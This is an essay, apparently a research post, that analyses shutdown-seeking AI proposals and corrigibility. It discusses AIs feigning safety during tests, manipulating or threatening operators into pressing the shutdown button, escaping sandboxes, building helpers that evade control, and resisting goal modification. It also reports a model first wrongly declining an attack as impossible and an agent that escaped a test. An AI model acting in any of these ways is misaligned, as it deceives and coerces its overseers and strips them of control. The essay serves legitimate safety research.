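An AI that is able to reach shutdown might not try. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, it first declined, saying that no improvement was possible. After several messages urging it to try, it found an improvement in about a week that made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. A shutdown-seeking AI might likewise dismiss a route to shutdown as impossible and turn to its secondary objective. A user could later get it to use that ability for some other purpose.

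The AI might also take a long time to reach shutdown. Conitzer prefers ways to shutdown that an AI will either complete right away or never complete. Code-breaking doesn't fit that preference well, because Claude took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital-signature standard.

An AI might deliberately delay its shutdown to rearrange the world so that its plan was sure to work, or to prepare backup plans in case it failed. Conitzer also describes a less obvious motive for delay. Suppose the AI knows of many similar AIs that also want to shut down. Because they reason in the same way, its decision to help them is evidence that they are helping it. If it follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would be the best news about the outcome, it may therefore help the others before pressing the button. An AI that follows causal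 decision theory would not have this reason to help, since it considers only the effects of its actions. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down without help from other AIs, which might remove the motive.

Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal does little to prevent two failures. A dangerous AI may realise it is being tested and imitate a safe one until its developers release it. An AI may also lose its shutdown goal spontaneously. People sometimes change what they want on a whim, or on purpose when fighting an addiction, and an advanced AI might be able to do the same.

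Because of these possibilities, developers can't conclude much from an AI that stays where it is. It may be unable to leave, or able but unwilling. Slime Mold Time Mold proposes checking the AI's goal by seeing whether it shuts itself down when given the opportunity. This would expose an AI that didn't hide its wish to keep running. An AI that was feigning safety might shut itself down anyway, if it expected the developers to restart it and then release it. And no test can rule out that the AI's goal will change afterward.

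### Restarting and dependence

The proof also requires people to stop building stronger AIs after a shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson want designers to build a new version with better barriers. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it can defeat the tripwire after a real warning. Suppose the model that scores 6 shuts itself down, and its developers raise the score needed for shutdown from 5 to 8. If their next model scores 7.5, it will be dangerous but unable to shut itself down.

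Conitzer accepts that a restart might make sense if people first studied what had happened and learned something that made them comfortable continuing. If they immediately made shutdown harder to reach, the failsafe would be pointless. Competing companies might do this repeatedly. Even if they fixed the cause of each shutdown, they would probably eventually meet a danger that nobody had anticipated. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it was reinforcing its safeguards, according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). A company might easily react the same way to an AI that had escaped just so that it could shut itself down.

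A tripwire that isn't triggered for years carries another risk. Conitzer imagines a very powerful AI that stays in its inner sandbox and does so much for people that they come to depend on it, possibly for their survival. If it eventually gets out and shuts down, people could go back to an earlier, weaker AI. But this might not help if the powerful AI got out because of some change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, since the earlier AI could then use the discovery too.

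A published result can quickly weaken a cryptographic lock. The attack on HAWK cut the expected work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and Anthropic released the attack with demonstration code. If a shutdown safe had relied on such a key, shutdown would have become much easier to reach for every AI that could read the paper.

### Successor AIs

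An AI could also shut down and leave another one running. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that has to produce a certain number of paperclips before people will shut it down, and that builds specialised AIs to help. Helpers that don't seek shutdown could be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI building other AIs faces the same difficulties as its designers. A helper might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way, so its maker has a reason to make it safe. Since shutdown is a safe goal for any task, the maker might well choose it for the helper.

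Gwern answered on the forum that an AI that wants its own shutdown need not care what any other AI does. Another reader described how this could go wrong if the AI builds a research assistant for its designers in exchange for the shutdown button. The AI keeps the assistant under control instead of giving it a safe goal. The designers inspect the assistant, approve it, and let the first AI shut down. The assistant then tries to escape human control.

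Goldstein and Robinson's reply works only while the maker is running, when a badly behaved helper could interfere with the maker's shutdown. Once the maker has shut down, the helper can no longer threaten that goal. Building a shutdown-seeking helper would also be risky for the maker, since the helper might shut itself down before finishing the paperclips. Gwern added that if models produce new versions of themselves, the versions without the shutdown goal will be the ones that survive.

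Conitzer counts the ability to release further AIs into the world as dangerous, so that ability would need its own route to shutdown. But this wouldn't work for an AI whose job is to build other AIs, because it could shut itself down before doing any work.

### When developers want the capability

Code-breaking seemed a natural example of an unwanted capability in 2023, but by 2026 some developers wanted it. Anthropic expects AI review to become a powerful tool for designing new cryptographic standards, and has begun auditing more schemes for weaknesses. A shutdown-seeking model whose shutdown button was locked in a cryptographic safe would shut itself down at about the point when it became good enough for this work.

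On the invented scale, an exit has to be below 7 to be safe. If useful cryptographic research takes a score of 8, any safe exit would shut the model down before it could do that research. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* had listed a similar potential issue, that every tripwire problem might be either so easy that any useful AI would solve it or so hard that an AI able to solve it would already be out of control.

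Designers could instead let the model shut down by doing something its work doesn't require, such as reaching the internet from an isolated research machine. However, a model that is good at finding flaws in software may also find them in the software that confines it. It could then escape and shut down long before its developers had finished using it.

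## Manipulation, threats and the comparison with corrigibility

An AI that wants to shut down could influence its operators to press the button, which may be easier than doing its work or breaking the lock that keeps it from shutting itself down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued mathematically that an agent will influence its operators in this way if it values shutdown too highly.

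### Why valuing shutdown leads to manipulation

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores the outcome with an ordinary utility function. If somebody does, it uses a second function that rewards shutting down.

Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10, that shutting down after a press is worth *c*, and that the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing. The agent can also influence them, at a cost that leaves its work worth only 9. If it dissuades them, the chance of a press falls to 10%. If it provokes them, the chance rises to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

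- leave them alone: 5 + 0.5*c*
- dissuade them: 8.1 + 0.1*c*
- provoke them: 0.9 + 0.9*c*

The agent dissuades the programmers if *c* is below 7.75 and provokes them if *c* is above 10.25. If it lost nothing by influencing people, it would be willing to leave them alone only when *c* was exactly 10.

Goldstein and Robinson's AI places no value on work for its own sake, so it always has an incentive to provoke its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with this incentive might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press the shutdown button.

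### Unsafe or useless

Goldstein and Robinson see two ways to turn this into an objection. The manipulation might hurt people, which would make the AI unsafe, or it might succeed so often that people kept shutting the AI down, which would make it useless. A critic could combine the two into a dilemma.

In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the AI would shut down and its designers could start again with another. This argument left out what the AI might do to people before they gave in, and Goldstein and Robinson dropped it from the published paper. There, they treat manipulation as one example of the general problem that a badly built barrier may let any dangerous ability develop too far. An AI that had learned to hack might use hacking to annoy or frighten people into shutting it down. They conclude that barriers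 are hard to build, but argue that the shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again.

Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The designers learn from this and change the next version so that misbehaving is less rewarding than doing the job. Disturbing pictures are easy to recover from. If the AI had attacked a power grid instead, the designers would also have learned something, but the failure would be hard to call safe.

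Soares and colleagues had already argued against trying to prevent manipulation by making it less rewarding. An AI penalized for deception still has the goals that deception would serve, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing people that its designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They thought it a mistake to build a system that searches for ways to harm people, even if its designers expect the search to fail. They wanted an AI with no incentive to manipulate people.

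Goldstein and Robinson say that manipulation would be a decisive objection only if someone showed that effective barriers are impossible to design. They are open to that possibility, especially for superintelligent AIs, but doubt that anyone could easily establish it. They also expect designers to get better at building barriers as AIs become more capable, perhaps with help from already vetted shutdown-seeking AIs.

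This standard may be fair for deciding whether the idea deserves more research, but it is too lenient for deciding whether to run a powerful AI. That decision requires evidence that the particular AI's barrier works.

### Harm as the quickest way out

A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft raised a more serious version of the objection, which is that the AI has an incentive to anger people into shutting it down whenever this is easier than its task. That might not matter much for small tasks, but people want advanced AIs for very hard ones, such as automating alignment research. Causing a catastrophe is far easier than doing such tasks well.

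The commenter compared this to "suicide by cop", in which a person provokes police officers into shooting them. The AI might carry out its threats, as long as it could do even more harm if people left it running. It might also prefer great harm to slight harm, because great harm makes shutdown more likely, but it would have to leave enough operators able to press the button.

Another commenter replied that any AI whose goal depends on human behaviour could make threats, so people should commit to shutting down a shutdown-seeking AI as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose its work but have a strong incentive to build better-aligned AIs.

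The first commenter answered with two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one demanding $100 for a staples factory and the other demanding to be shut down. People would respond to the first by trying to shut it down, which would stop it from making staples, so it has a reason not to make the threat. The same response would achieve the second AI's goal. People would also be more willing to give in to the second AI, since shutting it down stops the harm directly, whereas the first might take the money and blow up the building anyway.

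This is a good answer to the claim that shutdown-seeking AIs pose no special risk. Immediate compliance might still prevent harm, because an AI that expects people to give in at once only has to threaten them. But any AI that can make a plausible threat could then quickly get itself shut down without doing its work, so the policy makes the AI safer but less useful. It also protects people only if the AI believes they will comply.

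A single visit triggers Conitzer's website exit, so a manipulative AI would have something harmless to ask for. Conitzer thinks that perhaps any AI able to manipulate people dangerously could get someone to visit the site, but concedes that designers may misjudge such things.

### Making misbehaviour pay less

Goldstein and Robinson's draft suggested another remedy in a footnote that the published paper omits. Designers would give the AI the goal of achieving a "happy" shutdown and avoiding a "sad" one, with a separate button for each. Operators could then threaten a manipulative AI with the sad shutdown. But just as Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its off-switch, this AI has a reason to disable the sad button, which operators would need most in an emergency.

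In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson propose a "slow shutdown" instead. When the AI misbehaves, its designers reduce its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up its own shutdown. The AI may then decide that it would reach its goal sooner by doing its work.

Whether this deters the AI depends on how much it discounts delayed shutdown. For example, an AI might value immediate shutdown at 1 and multiply that value by 0.9 for each step of delay. Working for ten steps gives it a 0.9 probability of shutdown, while misbehaving for two steps gives it a 0.8 probability.

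| Course of action | Steps | Probability of shutdown | Value with discounting | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| Misbehave, fast shutdown | 2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Misbehave, 20-step delay | 22 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

With a fast shutdown, the discounting AI prefers to misbehave. The 20-step delay makes work the better option, though seven steps would be enough. But longer tasks need longer delays. If the work took 100 steps, the designers would need a delay of 97.

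The last column shows that the delay makes no difference to an AI that doesn't discount. It prefers to work only because work is more likely to end in shutdown. If misbehaving succeeded with probability 0.95, the AI would misbehave however long the delay was. To deter it, the designers would have to convince it that they might never shut it down after it had done harm, which is a strange promise to make about a dangerous AI.

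A slow shutdown might not deter even an impatient AI if it discounts by its own steps instead of by the clock. At a tenth of its normal speed, it would take only two steps during a delay that would normally last 20 steps. Misbehaving would then be worth about 0.52, still more than working.

Designers also have a reason to want patient AIs. Thornley argues that an agent must be at least minimally patient to be useful, and that more patient agents can be more useful. He also proves that, under certain conditions, even a minimally patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to manipulate its shutdown button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Slow shutdown therefore works best on impatient AIs, which are the least suited to long projects.

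### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues looked for an agent that would not care whether anyone pressed its shutdown button. Armstrong (2010) had introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A superintelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

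Soares and colleagues do this by adding a correction term, *f*, to the agent's utility:

- if nobody presses the button: utility = ordinary utility
- if somebody presses it: utility = shutdown utility + *f*

where

*f* = (expected ordinary utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses).

If the agent expects 10 from ordinary work and 2 from shutting down, *f* is 8, and the agent expects 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. It therefore won't sacrifice anything to change the chance of a press. After a press, the agent can no longer affect *f*, so it still does best by shutting down.

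However, the agent has no reason to ensure that other systems it builds will shut down. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery. If the software responds to shutdown commands, the agent's work is worth 10. If the software ignores them, the work is slightly easier and worth 10.1, but the shutdown utility falls from 2 to −100 because the machinery would keep running. The correction term rises from 8 to 110.1 to compensate. The agent then expects 10.1 instead of 10, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it writes the software that ignores shutdown commands.

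The correction term also gives the agent a reason to shut itself down after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent's ordinary utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected ordinary utility given no press is 10. The correction term gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people will press the button.

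Goldstein and Robinson say the main advantage of utility indifference over their proposal is that it avoids manipulation. The coin example suggests they concede too much, because an indifferent agent may also provoke people into shutting it down. They think the main disadvantage of utility indifference is that it requires a precise weighting of utilities, which would be considerably harder to teach an AI than a simple shutdown goal. That seems right, though nobody has shown that the simple goal can be taught reliably either.

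### Is a shutdown-seeking AI corrigible?

Soares and colleagues set four conditions for corrigibility. The AI must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must keep itself and any systems it creates open to correction.

A shutdown-seeking AI would welcome being turned off, but Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because it would be less likely to shut down without that goal. The designers could avoid this resistance by shutting the AI down first and changing it while it was off. The AI would have no reason to object if it wanted only to shut down once, though it might object if it wanted to stay off permanently.

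A shutdown-seeking AI doesn't meet corrigibility's condition on manipulation, since it has a motive to manipulate people whenever that is easier than working. It would partly meet the condition on repairs, because it would fix a broken shutdown button but would have no reason to report a broken lock on the safe that holds the button. It would also have little reason to care whether people could shut down other systems after it had been shut down itself.

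Goldstein and Robinson accept that their AI may not be especially corrigible, but argue that it can be safe anyway. Its safety depends on the barrier, because a shutdown-seeking AI would use a flaw in the barrier to get out, whereas a corrigible AI would help its designers fix the flaw.

### Thornley's theorem and alternative

Thornley focuses on the shutdown button and sets aside repairs and modification. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices affect only the probability of a press. Given six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will reliably try to cause a press, and an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will try to prevent one.

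Most of the conditions are hard to give up. Two of them, for example, are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better. Designers could more plausibly break the condition that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, by training it to dislike doing so. But Thornley doubts they could be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough to rely on.

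Training a shutdown-seeking AI in this way would be especially awkward, because its designers want it to influence them. It is supposed to get them to press the button by doing good work, not by frightening or deceiving them. To tell these apart, the AI would need to understand what people want from it. But Goldstein and Robinson chose shutdown as a goal partly to avoid teaching an AI about human values.

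Thornley doubts that shutdown-seeking agents would be very useful. He proposes instead training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length and to choose randomly between runs of different lengths. He argues that these "POST-agents" would pursue their goals competently but would not give anything up to make an early shutdown more or less likely.

### The safety tax

A safety measure that makes an AI less useful imposes what Goldstein and Robinson call a safety tax. If the tax is high, some firms may not adopt the measure, and even a few such firms could create serious risks. A shutdown-seeking AI that kept manipulating people into turning it off would impose a high safety tax.

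Time an AI wasted looking for ways to shut down would add to the tax. Conitzer accepts that a current language model might do nothing else if someone simply gave it the shutdown goal, but expects commercial pressure to correct this, because companies will want agents that make good decisions when handling users' purchases, for example. A company might still leave out the shutdown goal to avoid losing even a little time.

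Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Developers would use them to test the safety of their methods, then build AIs with other goals, such as making paperclips, for release. The released AIs would have no motive to manipulate users into turning them off. But Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that these AIs would also lack the tripwire, which the two had called perhaps the proposal's biggest advantage.

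The tests might not reveal much about the released AIs either. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to teach than other goals. If so, a method that works for shutdown may still fail for a harder goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips may also resist shutdown, which a shutdown-seeking AI would never do during testing.

David Thorstad also discusses the safety tax in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, but his target is Thornley's POST-agents. The paper cites Goldstein and Robinson in its introduction but doesn't assess their proposal. In Thorstad's example, an agent plays a simple game in which it collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. A POST-agent chooses randomly between the short and long games, however many coins the long game offers.

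A shutdown-seeking AI would lose value differently, by ending a useful run as soon as it found an easier way to get shut down than doing its work. Thorstad's argument doesn't show how large that loss would be. His definition of the shutdown problem is more favourable to such an AI than Thornley's, because it doesn't forbid agents from causing their own shutdown. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that this would be undesirable when an agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. But the definition requires the agent to pursue its goals competently the rest of the time, and for a shutdown-seeking AI, competence could include finding the quickest way to make people turn it off.
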